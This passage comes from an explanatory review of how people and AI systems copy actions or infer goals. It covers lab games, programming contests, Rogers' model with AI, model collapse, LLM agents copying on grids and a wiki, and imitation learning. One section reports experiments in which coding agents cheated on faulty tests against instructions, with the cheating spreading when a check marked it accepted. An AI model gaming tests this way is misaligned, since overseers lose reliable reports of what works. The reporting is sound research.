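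Players who inherited a recipe still had to make the tool again before they could combine it with anything else. At the start of the fourth session, people working alone needed 3.2 minutes to remake their tools, leaving 87% of the session for new ideas. The fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes to remake a shorter list of items, leaving 65%. The record also left out failed combinations, which people working alone might remember but newcomers would have to rule out for themselves.

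This comparison gives the lone learner four times as long as anyone in the chain, and outside the laboratory nobody has four lifetimes, so it isn't good evidence that copying is worse than working alone. Derex and colleagues therefore doubt that an experiment can test whether culture exceeds what one person could invent. Giving people more time doesn't solve the problem. When other students worked alone for 50 minutes without a break, they tried about 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second, presumably because they were tired or bored.

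Short tasks also distort the comparison between copying actions and copying goals. In the fishing game with baits, a player who knows which fish to catch can find the right bait in a few clicks, while a real fisherman might need a season. Because the games make *m* so small, they are likely to make goal copying look easier than it usually is. They can still show whether people shift toward copying actions or copying goals when the world becomes less stable or a goal becomes harder to infer, but not how fast the world must change before a cook, sailor or farmer should stop following an inherited procedure.

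### Programming contests

Observations outside the laboratory can involve larger problems and people who care about solving them. Miu's thesis, which also reports on the second tournament, analyses a series of online programming contests. Contestants submitted programs to solve a difficult problem, the organisers' computer scored them, and everyone could read and reuse the code. Copying a rival's program in full took almost no effort and introduced no errors.

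The best scores improved mostly through small changes to the leading program. Now and then somebody submitted a very different program, which usually did worse but occasionally produced a large advance. The programs became more alike as a contest went on. Similarly, in the second tournament, populations of agents settled on a few highly refined behaviours.

Contestants improved programs even though their rivals could copy the improvements at once, which agents in the tournament often avoided doing. They may have been competing for recognition as well as for the final prize, and a contestant whose program takes the lead gets some recognition even if a rival soon overtakes it. The agents got no such reward for refining a behaviour. The most successful contestants copied at some times and tried out their own ideas at others.

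These are observations, so they can't establish that flexibility caused the success. Skilled programmers may find it easier both to understand other people's code and to write their own. The contests also provide little evidence about outdated knowledge, because the problem stayed the same throughout and programs that worked early on kept working.

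## People and AI systems copying one another

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and many people now ask them questions instead of finding out for themselves. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to Rogers' model to test whether a population would be better off with one.

### An AI system in Rogers' model

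The simulation has 1,000 agents. In each step, the environment has a 1% chance of changing (*u* = 0.01), and a change makes everyone's behaviour wrong. Agents whose behaviour suits the current environment are "adapted". They survive the step with probability 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the rest, and the survivors' offspring replace the dead.

Individual learning succeeds with a probability of 0.66, and a 5% penalty for learning this way lowers the figure to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. Multiplying by the survival rate gives 0.58, the average adaptation of a population in which nobody copies.

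Copying carries no penalty. A copier can learn from a random agent or from the AI, which learns from the whole population after every step. The AI's chance of giving the right answer equals the share of the population that is adapted.

Average adaptation settled at 0.58 with the AI, the same as without it. Collins and colleagues also raised the penalty for copying other agents or made such copying less reliable. This made the AI relatively more attractive, but average adaptation stayed the same. An AI that reproduces the population's average is right only as often as a person chosen at random. It makes copying easier, which in Rogers' model only increases the number of copiers.

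This result rests on the simulations, because the accompanying formula doesn't match them. With these numbers, the formula puts copiers 8% below the population average whatever the mix of learners, which would mean copying could never spread.

### Overriding the AI

Collins and colleagues first tried making the AI unavailable whenever individual learning was more likely to succeed. Agents relied on the AI much less, but average adaptation didn't change. In the models where choosing when to copy helps, some individuals have better evidence than others. In this model, all agents have roughly the same chance of success, so the rule turns the AI off for all of them at once.

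Critical learning did help. Agents asked the AI, and learned individually if its answer turned out to be wrong. If the AI is right 58% of the time, a critical learner ends up wrong only when both the AI and its own attempt fail, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.42 × 0.373 = 0.84.

The AI then learns from a better-informed population, which improves its next answers. Adaptation rose at change rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, though critical learning was less effective when the world changed very fast. The model assumes that agents can tell without effort whether an answer worked. This assumption is reasonable for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but not for pension advice.

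Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI learned from a population of critical learners. Beyond a certain point, more frequent updates made little difference. Updating too rarely lowered average adaptation, especially when the environment changed quickly.

### When using the AI weakens people's own learning

Someone who always asks an AI may get worse at finding things out alone. To represent this, Collins and colleagues multiplied an agent's chance of success at individual learning by 0.9 each time it learned from the AI. After seven uses, the chance falls from 62.7% to 30%. If the AI is right 58% of the time, a critical learner whose chance has fallen this far succeeds 71% of the time instead of 84%.

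When the AI was the only source to copy, average adaptation fell below the level that critical learners otherwise reached. When agents could also copy people, the population gradually switched to doing so and adaptation stayed high, even though copying people carried a larger penalty. A population whose adaptation had already declined recovered as its members gradually stopped learning from the AI. The factor of 0.9 is an assumption, so the simulation shows what such a loss of skill could do, but not whether real users suffer one.

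### Choosing among several AI systems

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the same simulation to three AI systems. One learned from agents that had just copied, another from agents that had just learned individually, and the third from everyone. Agents also differed in how well they learned individually.

Average adaptation was 0.578 when agents chose at random among the AI systems and among one another. It rose to 0.926 when a central program, the orchestrator, tracked how well each source was doing and directed every agent to the best one available. It reached this level even though agents could copy only their ten nearest neighbours and one AI system was always unavailable.

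Turning off a single AI had failed, but the orchestrator succeeded because its sources differed. Bhatt and colleagues show mathematically that choosing among sources helps only if they differ in performance or cost. But the orchestrator also needs current information about which sources are right, which somebody has to get from the world.

They also tested guidance on real people, who answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and could give up points to hand any question to an AI or another person. In a pilot without help, people got about 60% right. They got 58% when they decided freely when to hand over a question, about 61% when they received suggestions from the orchestrator, and 65.2% when they also had to hand over the next question of the same type after a mistake.

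These differences are small, partly because there was little to gain from handing questions to the AI. The AI, a much weaker model than current ones, beat the average person only on college questions (51% against 44%). An average person who handed over just those questions would have scored about 62%. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that the forced handovers also made people more alert.

### One system that everyone consults

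If a single AI learns only from its users, and everyone consults it and no other source, the population resembles one in Rogers' model where the share of copiers, *p*, is close to 1. The AI's answers then come from people who consulted it earlier. If *p* reaches 1, nobody is checking answers against the world, however many people contributed to them.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, worked this out for people who either look up a fact themselves or ask an AI trained on what people write. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. Suppose that looking up a fact costs 0.3, 5% of facts change between one version of the AI and the next, and people write all the training text. Le's formula then gives:

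| Share of people who ask the AI (*p*) | AI's accuracy, and so the payoff of asking it | Payoff of looking up the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.70 |

People who notice these payoffs stop switching to the AI once 88% have switched, when everyone earns what they would without it. More than 88% could switch if people overestimated the AI's accuracy or had lost the ability to learn for themselves.

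If the AI writes part of its own training text, more people have to keep looking things up. The share of people who have to do so rises from 12% to 31% when the AI writes 60% of the text. It rises to 32% if people write all the text but the AI always repeats the majority's answer, because the AI then reports a new fact only after it becomes the majority view.

The average payoff stays at 0.70 only if looking things up has the same cost for everyone. When Le let the cost vary evenly across people from 0 to 0.6, with 30% of the text coming from the AI, the average payoff rose to 0.84. People with low costs kept the AI accurate, and those with high costs gained most from asking it. Checking answers also helps. If the cost is 0.3 to look up a fact and 0.05 to check an answer, some people check, and the average payoff settles at 0.93.

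In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) consider how using AI can benefit each person but may leave everyone worse off than before. This may happen if widespread use causes enough model collapse, which is the loss of accuracy and variety in AI systems trained on the output of earlier ones. The harm depends on how severe the collapse is and how much incentive people have to do the task without AI.

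Le also trained real language models, though very small ones, on sentences about where 2,000 invented people lived. In one version, 30% of each generation's text was current and the previous model wrote the rest. The table shows the share of people for whom the models named the current city, with the share for whom they named a former one in brackets:

| How the next model started | Nobody moved | 40% moved between generations |
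|---|---|---|
| From the same original model each time | 19% (0%) | 12% (8%) |
| From the previous generation's model | 65% (0%) | 28% (21%) |

Models trained only on current text were right for about 55% of people. In the first row, therefore, inaccurate copying destroyed more knowledge than change did. Models that built on their predecessors kept more true facts, but also more outdated ones.

### An AI that experiments for itself

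The comparison with a population of copiers no longer holds if the AI tests its answers against the world. AI systems that run the code they write already do this to some extent. When Collins and colleagues let their simulated AI learn individually, average adaptation rose substantially if its learning used few resources and usually succeeded, even if people accepted its answers without checking. If its learning used few resources but often failed, adaptation fell unless people were critical learners.

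In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would learn and pass on a machine's discovery. In their game, 1,155 people chose routes through networks of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points. People tend to avoid such losses, but a learning program found the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, the time people needed for six.

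The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Later players saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to copy, without knowing which were machines.

In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations with machines, and in 9 of them, people still used it in the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of the populations with machines could describe the strategy in words, which means that many understood what they had copied.

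In an accompanying simulation, the machines' lasting advantage disappeared when agents copied at random rather than using scores to choose whom to copy. The experiment can't show how long a machine's discovery stays useful in a changing world, because the best strategy never changed. Where discoveries go out of date, the AI would have to keep experimenting.

### Agents that search together

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) examines copying among language-model agents. Groups of 16 agents did a search task that people had done in an earlier experiment. In each of 15 rounds, each agent picked a point on a 101 by 101 grid, trying to find places with high payoffs. It could see all the earlier choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The researchers counted a choice as copying if it was within three grid units of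 a neighbour's choice in the previous round.

They compared agents with standard instructions, agents told to start at a random point, people, and two statistical search programs:

| | Share of choices that were copies | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, standard instructions | 77% | 0.25 |
| Agents, random start | 86% | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Statistical search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

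The language-model agents copied more than people did, but the agents that copied more didn't earn much more. Frequent copying can't fully explain this weak relationship, since the search programs copied about as often and their copying was closely related to payoff. He and colleagues think the agents mostly copied positions without paying enough attention to what those positions earned. But a correlation can't establish this, and the measure of copying also counts agents that reached the same area independently.

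With the standard instructions, the agents made 7,677 of their 7,680 opening choices at the exact centre of the grid, so they could learn almost nothing new from their neighbours. Telling them to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. By the last round, the agents were typically 2 to 3 units apart, compared with 10 for people. Identical agents may therefore need deliberate variety before copying can help them much. He and colleagues tested only one language model, and people had searched different grids, so the comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between the two sets of instructions.

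### Conventions on a public wiki

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of AI agents that wrote on a small public wiki in May and June 2026. Each agent ran for an hour or two and kept no memory afterward, but later agents could read what it had written. The researchers tried to reproduce three of the agents' choices with simple models in which the probability that an agent picks an option is roughly proportional to how common that option is among the choices it can see.

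In the model, an agent first chooses where to write. It starts a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks a random line from the list of the last 100 edits. Writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list, so others are more likely to pick it. The model predicted that 2.8% of pages would attract at least 20 usernames, and 3.1% did.

Agents also had to choose a username, and most combined words such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". The model builds each name from three pieces, and each piece is either copied from one of the last 30 names or, 7% of the time, newly invented. This produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, but the researchers set the 7% partly to get that match, so it isn't a test of the model. The model also reproduced how often agents used the other pieces, both common and rare, which is better evidence for it.

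For wording, the model adds the agent's own habits to copying. The chance that an agent uses form A rather than form B is

habit for A + (1 − habit for A − habit for B) × share of A on the page.

If both habits are 0.05 and 80% of the uses on the page are A, the next agent writes A 77% of the time. Habits were weakest for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, and stronger for capital letters and number formats. When the page mostly used one form and recent edits elsewhere mostly used another, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page was fairly consistent but pages differed from one another, and the model reproduced this pattern.

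None of the three models includes a judgement of quality. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer such a population. Their conclusion is most convincing for arbitrary conventions, where one form works as well as another, and it doesn't show that the agents would copy a wrong answer as readily as a username. The record also doesn't show what each agent read, and similar agents doing similar tasks may make some of the same choices without copying. The terms coined on the wiki are the best evidence of copying, because an agent that hadn't seen them was unlikely to invent them.

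### Cheating that spreads by copying

An experimenter can control what agents see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which agents solved programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially designed to pass a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

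Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

To test whether the label mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its recorded outcome. Agents were much more likely to copy the cheat when it was labelled "accepted". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. They may have learned a method from the example as well as taking it as permission.

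In the first computer tournament, copying worked because demonstrators had filtered out behaviours with low payoffs. The acceptance label also filters behaviour, but its standard is faulty, so it promotes the cheat and marks correct code as a failure. Attending more closely to payoffs might have helped the agents on the grid, but it would make this problem worse.

Vaid also placed one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

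Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How readily agents copy a cheat therefore depends on both the model and what they see. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

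## When an AI system should copy a human procedure and when it should infer the goal

The agents that copied a cheat passed the faulty test but defeated its purpose. Engineers who train machines from human demonstrations also have to choose between copying actions and copying goals, and have a method for each.

### Cloning actions and inferring rewards

Behaviour cloning is the machine version of action copying. Engineers record what an expert saw and did at each step, then train a program to predict the action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine version of goal copying. It starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward (a number that scores each result) that would explain it. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it.

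The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a driver who turns right at a particular intersection. A system trained to copy the driver learns to turn right there, while inverse reinforcement learning is used to try to infer the reason for the turn, such as wanting the quickest way to the station.

Cloning requires less from the engineers. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that it needs no knowledge of the reward or of how the environment responds to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the program can practise in the environment once it has a reward, and this practice is a large part of *m*, the effort needed to reconstruct the goal. Cloning can also capture skills that are hard to write down as a goal, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI*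 (2026).

A clone's errors compound. A slightly misplaced grip can lead to a situation the expert never got into, where the clone has nothing to copy. Suppose a clone goes wrong with a probability of 1% at each step and never recovers. It spends an average of 0.5 steps off course over 10 steps and about 2 over 20, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that letting the program practise in the environment reduces this problem. The evolutionary models leave out compounding errors because their action copiers choose only once, but these errors can make a clone fail at a long task even if *u* is zero.

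A clone can also learn the wrong cue, an older problem that researchers call causal confusion. For example, a dashboard indicator may light up when a driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the indicator is on, but the indicator stays off until somebody brakes.

### Several goals can explain the same actions

Suppose a courier always takes the river road, which is the fastest route and has no tolls. The courier may want to save time or money, and either goal explains every trip. If the river road closes and the only alternatives are a fast toll road and a slow free one, the two goals lead to different choices.

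*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) explains that even perfect knowledge of what an expert does doesn't narrow the possible rewards down to one. Some methods pick any reward that fits, and earlier studies found that these often fail in new settings. Others plan for the worst of the possible rewards, which can make them too cautious. The paper proposes averaging over the possible rewards. For the courier, that might mean taking a third road that is fairly quick and has a small toll.

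Watching the courier make the same trip another hundred times wouldn't reveal the goal, but a single trip in a town where the fastest road has a toll might. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent work showing that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can be enough. The paper offers a way to choose those settings, since an expert's time is often more expensive than changing the environment. A long period of stability is therefore poor preparation for copying goals, because when the first change comes, the learner has seen many demonstrations but few that distinguish one goal from another.

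Inferring a goal also requires an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. Some methods assume the expert always takes the best action, while others assume only that the expert is more likely to take better actions. If a tired clerk skips a safety check, a program that treats every action as the best one will infer that the check is worthless. In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model, goal copiers went wrong only when their demonstrators did, but a machine can infer the wrong goal from a demonstrator who got everything right.

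### Comparisons in changed environments

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares cloning with several ways of inferring rewards in RecSim, a simulated recommendation service. After the programs had learned from demonstrations, the researchers made each task's preferred genre increasingly scarce among the items on offer. Cloning was competitive when conditions stayed the same, but it got worse the more they changed.

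The paper's own method of inferring rewards earned the highest return throughout, with no clear decline in unfamiliar situations. Two other methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost about 17 percentage points for each additional 10% of activity that the demonstrations didn't cover. A program that infers a reward can therefore be as fragile as a clone if the reward is accurate only for familiar situations.

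Two features of this test favoured reward inference. First, the simulation was simple enough for exact planning in the changed environment, as if someone had told the fisherman which fish each bait now catches. A real system would have to find that out. Second, the researchers ran this comparison only in RecSim, because plausible changes in their other two environments didn't move behaviour far enough from the demonstrations. Many changes may be like that, and they should give a clone less trouble. For a machine, the rule's *u* should therefore count only the changes that make the demonstrated actions fail.

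Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, take a middle course. Their program first learns from exploratory data which situations different behaviors lead to. Given a few expert demonstrations, it then looks for a task whose solution resembles what the expert did, while allowing for the worst change in the environment within a set limit. In tests with three simulated bodies, this precaution substantially improved performance when conditions such as friction changed, and the program stayed competitive when they didn't.

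The limit has to allow for small changes that accumulate. According to the formula Agrawal and colleagues derive, if a program looks about 100 steps ahead, a 0.1% chance that each step's outcome changes can shift the mix of situations it encounters by up to 10%.

### Following an expert without a map

In simulations that Keßler and colleagues published in April 2026, agents that had followed an expert did badly after it left unless they had also learned a map of the grid. This happened even when nothing else changed, as well as when the researchers swapped two rewards or moved the starting squares.

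Details of the design may have made the collapse worse. The agents without a map followed the expert as if there were no walls, and Keßler and colleagues tuned the social learners' settings for the ten episodes with the expert but the solo learners' settings for all twenty. The collapse affected only agents that followed the expert's position. Agents that gave extra value to the expert's actions kept a stable score without a map when the rewards and starting squares stayed the same.

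A pure behaviour clone learns which action comes next but not what the action changes, so it doesn't build such a map. An AI system that carries out a human procedure could also record the effect of each step and learn how the process works before anyone tells it the purpose. It would still need a measure of success to plan with, which Keßler and colleagues' agents had because they received their own rewards throughout.

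### Combining advice with experience

People can also explain things, and an explanation can include actions, goals and rules about how the world works. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested how much written advice adds to direct experience. In their study, 120 people played video games made of coloured squares and had to discover what each colour did and how to win. A third of the players learned only by playing. The others also read a message from an earlier player, who was either a person or a computer model.

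The computer model considers 20 candidate sets of rules at a time and judges them with this formula:

P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules).

A language model estimates how likely a person would be to write the message if they believed a given set of rules. The advice "avoid yellow" therefore favours rules under which yellow squares are deadly. If the player then touches a yellow square and survives, that experience counts against those rules, so the learner can overrule the advice.

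Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the computer model. Messages that explained in detail how to win were especially useful. In four of the games, players who had read warnings died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped people least in games that depended on quick reactions.

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, players who had read a false warning about harmless green blocks avoided them completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times. Experience can correct bad advice, but a false warning keeps the learner from getting that experience. Taylor-Davies found the same problem with foragers who wrongly believed that safe mushrooms were poisonous.

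Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten agents, each with two lives and a message from the previous agent. Performance improved over generations in most games. But one game had two workable strategies, and a message could describe only one, which sometimes steered later agents away from the other.

The rules of the games never changed, so the study doesn't show how the computer model would handle outdated advice. It does show that advice combined with experience is better than experience alone. It doesn't show that explanations are better than procedures, because it didn't include a player who copied recorded moves.

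### Allowing for mistaken goals

The basic rule for choosing whether to copy actions or goals assumes that a goal copier always gets the goal right. The following extension is only an illustration and uses invented numbers.

Let *g* be the chance of inferring the right goal, and let *h* be the loss from pursuing a wrong one, as a share of *b*. With *b* = 1, goal inference earns

*g* − (1 − *g*)*h* − *m*.

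Copying the action still earns 1 − *u*. Copying is therefore better when

*u* < (1 − *g*)(1 + *h*) + *m*.

With *m* = 0.05, the highest change rates at which copying wins are:

| Chance of inferring the right goal (*g*) | Wrong goal earns nothing (*h* = 0) | Wrong goal loses *b* (*h* = 1) | Wrong goal loses twice *b* (*h* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
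| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

An AI system that usually understands what people want may still do better by following an old procedure if its rare misunderstandings do a lot of harm. But outdated procedures can do a lot of harm too. The formula keeps the assumption from Rogers' model that a wrong action loses *b*. If it lost twice that, the threshold for *g* = 0.9 and *h* = 2 would fall from 0.35 to 0.23.

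### Copying first and checking

At *u* = 0.2 and *h* = 0, with *g* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.05 as before, copying earns 0.80 and goal inference earns 0.85. A system can do better by copying first, as a critical learner does, and inferring the goal only if the copied action fails. Half of all resets leave the old action right, so it fails 10% of the time. If a check costs 0.02 and catches every failure before it does any harm, the average payoff is

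0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.965.

If a wrong goal loses twice *b*, the payoff is only 0.65 for goal inference alone but still 0.945 for copying with a check. If *h* is zero and the check misses half of the failures, copying with a check has a payoff of about 0.87, slightly better than inferring the goal every time.

However, a check needs a standard of success, which is already part of the goal. The calculation assumes that somebody can supply the right standard with almost no effort. That is sometimes realistic, because a partial standard can be much easier to state than the whole goal. A baker can say that a loaf must rise without describing everything that makes it good. But a standard can also be faulty, like the tests in Vaid's experiments.

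*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need such a standard. The method starts with many policies, or rules for choosing actions, that all agree with the expert's recorded actions. It runs one, compares its choices with those of a small set of the others, and stops at the first disagreement. For example, a car that has learned only on dry roads would pull over in a blizzard if policies that agreed on dry roads chose different actions there.

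The method needs recordings of the situations the expert encountered in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there. Goel and colleagues prove that there is a way to randomly choose sets of 20 comparison policies that, on average, stop in time in at least 95% of these recordings, no matter which candidate policy is the expert's.

This check can detect when the demonstrations don't show which action to take, but not when the expert's method has stopped working. If all the candidate policies agree on an outdated action, the system will carry it out. The check guarantees that the system will do about as well as the expert until the system stops, so the guarantee is only as good as the expert's behaviour in the new environment.

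### A procedure for paying invoices

Suppose an AI system takes over a company's procedure for paying suppliers, which a clerk wrote down two years ago. The clerk finds the supplier's record through a series of menus. If a supplier asks to change its bank details, the clerk telephones the number already on file before making the change. The clerk pays all approved invoices on the 25th of the month. The models suggest asking the same questions about each step, and the answers might be:

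| | Menus | Telephone call | Payment date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that the step resets | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that it has reset after two years | 75% | 10% | 36% |
| What is likely to change | How to find the record | How to reach the supplier | Whether the company wants to pay late |
| Whether success has filtered it | Yes, through daily use | Partly: the company added it after a fraud | No: nobody has tried another date |
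| When failure shows | At once | Weeks later | Only if someone compares dates |

The menus have probably changed, but their purpose is obvious, so the system can look for the record using whatever method now works. It could also try the old menus first, since any failure would be immediately apparent.

With the telephone call, by contrast, the system might infer that the purpose is to get the supplier's confirmation, and email the address on the request because that is quicker. If a fraudster sent the request, the fraudster would confirm it. With *g* = 0.9, *m* = 0.05 and a loss ten times the normal benefit, the threshold is 0.1 × 11 + 0.05 = 1.15. A probability cannot exceed 1, so in this example copying the call is better than acting on a guess about its purpose, however old the procedure is.

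A clerk's success is also a poor guide to whether the call is needed. Most requests are genuine, so a clerk who skips the call saves time and may get away with it for years. If the system learned from the clerks who processed the most invoices, it might learn to skip the call. Success was a more reliable guide in the first computer tournament, where failures showed at once.

The payment date raises a different problem. The company may once have paid late to hold on to its cash, but now prefer a discount for paying early. Both the date and the reason for it would then be obsolete, and studying the clerk's past payments more closely wouldn't reveal the new preference. The system should ask whoever now decides when to pay.

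The answers differ so much between steps that it would be a mistake to copy or replace the whole procedure. The probabilities are guesses, but a company could estimate some of them from its own records, for example of how often its software has changed.

### Payoffs are not approval

The evolutionary models don't transfer directly to AI, because they measure success in descendants. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings or automatic tests and keep the versions that score well. This is also a kind of selection, but it favours whatever earns approval. Safe food nourishes a rat whether or not other rats approve of it, but a person who doesn't notice a mistake can give a wrong answer a high rating. Findings about copying successful demonstrators therefore apply to AI only to the extent that the measure of success reflects real benefit.

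The models also assume that everybody wants the same thing and learns for their own benefit. An AI system usually acts for someone else, who may not be the person it learned from. For example, a clerk may keep three copies of every form to avoid blame. Inverse reinforcement learning could correctly infer that goal, but the system works for the employer, who wants the suppliers paid.

The effort needed to copy a procedure or infer its goal also differs between people and machines. People often infer goals effortlessly, whereas a computer may need many trials to recover a reward but can copy a written procedure of 100 steps without error. But the kind of program that Agrawal and colleagues build on can, after expensive general training, adapt to a new task from a few demonstrations within seconds or minutes, so its *m* may be small for each new task. We therefore can't use estimates of *m*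 from people to determine the rate of change at which a machine should switch from copying actions to inferring goals, and estimates from one kind of machine may not apply to another.

The rule also depends only on the average payoff. If 1,000 offices each have a clerk who has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a step, about 100 offices will get it wrong and can learn from the rest. If they all use the same AI system, there may be a 10% chance that every office gets it wrong.

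### Instructions, intentions and asking

OpenAI takes a position on this choice in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 announcement of a new version, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover, and that they should also remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

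According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. For example, the model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself.

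This is what one developer wants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in hard cases.

According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also tells models to seek clarification when they need it, which the learners in the evolutionary models can't do. Suppose asking always produces the right answer but uses up a share *a* of the benefit. Asking then yields 1 − *a*, so it is better than copying when *a* < *u*, and better than inferring the goal when *a* < (1 − *g*)(1 + *h*) + *m*. With *u* = 0.2, *g* = 0.9, *m* = 0.05 and *h* = 2, the system should ask if doing so uses up less than 20% of the benefit.

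People don't always know the purpose of a procedure they follow, however. An AI system that asked Fijian women why they have their food taboos would get several different answers. Copying the taboos themselves would be safer, because some of the goals the women gave might permit eating a dangerous fish.
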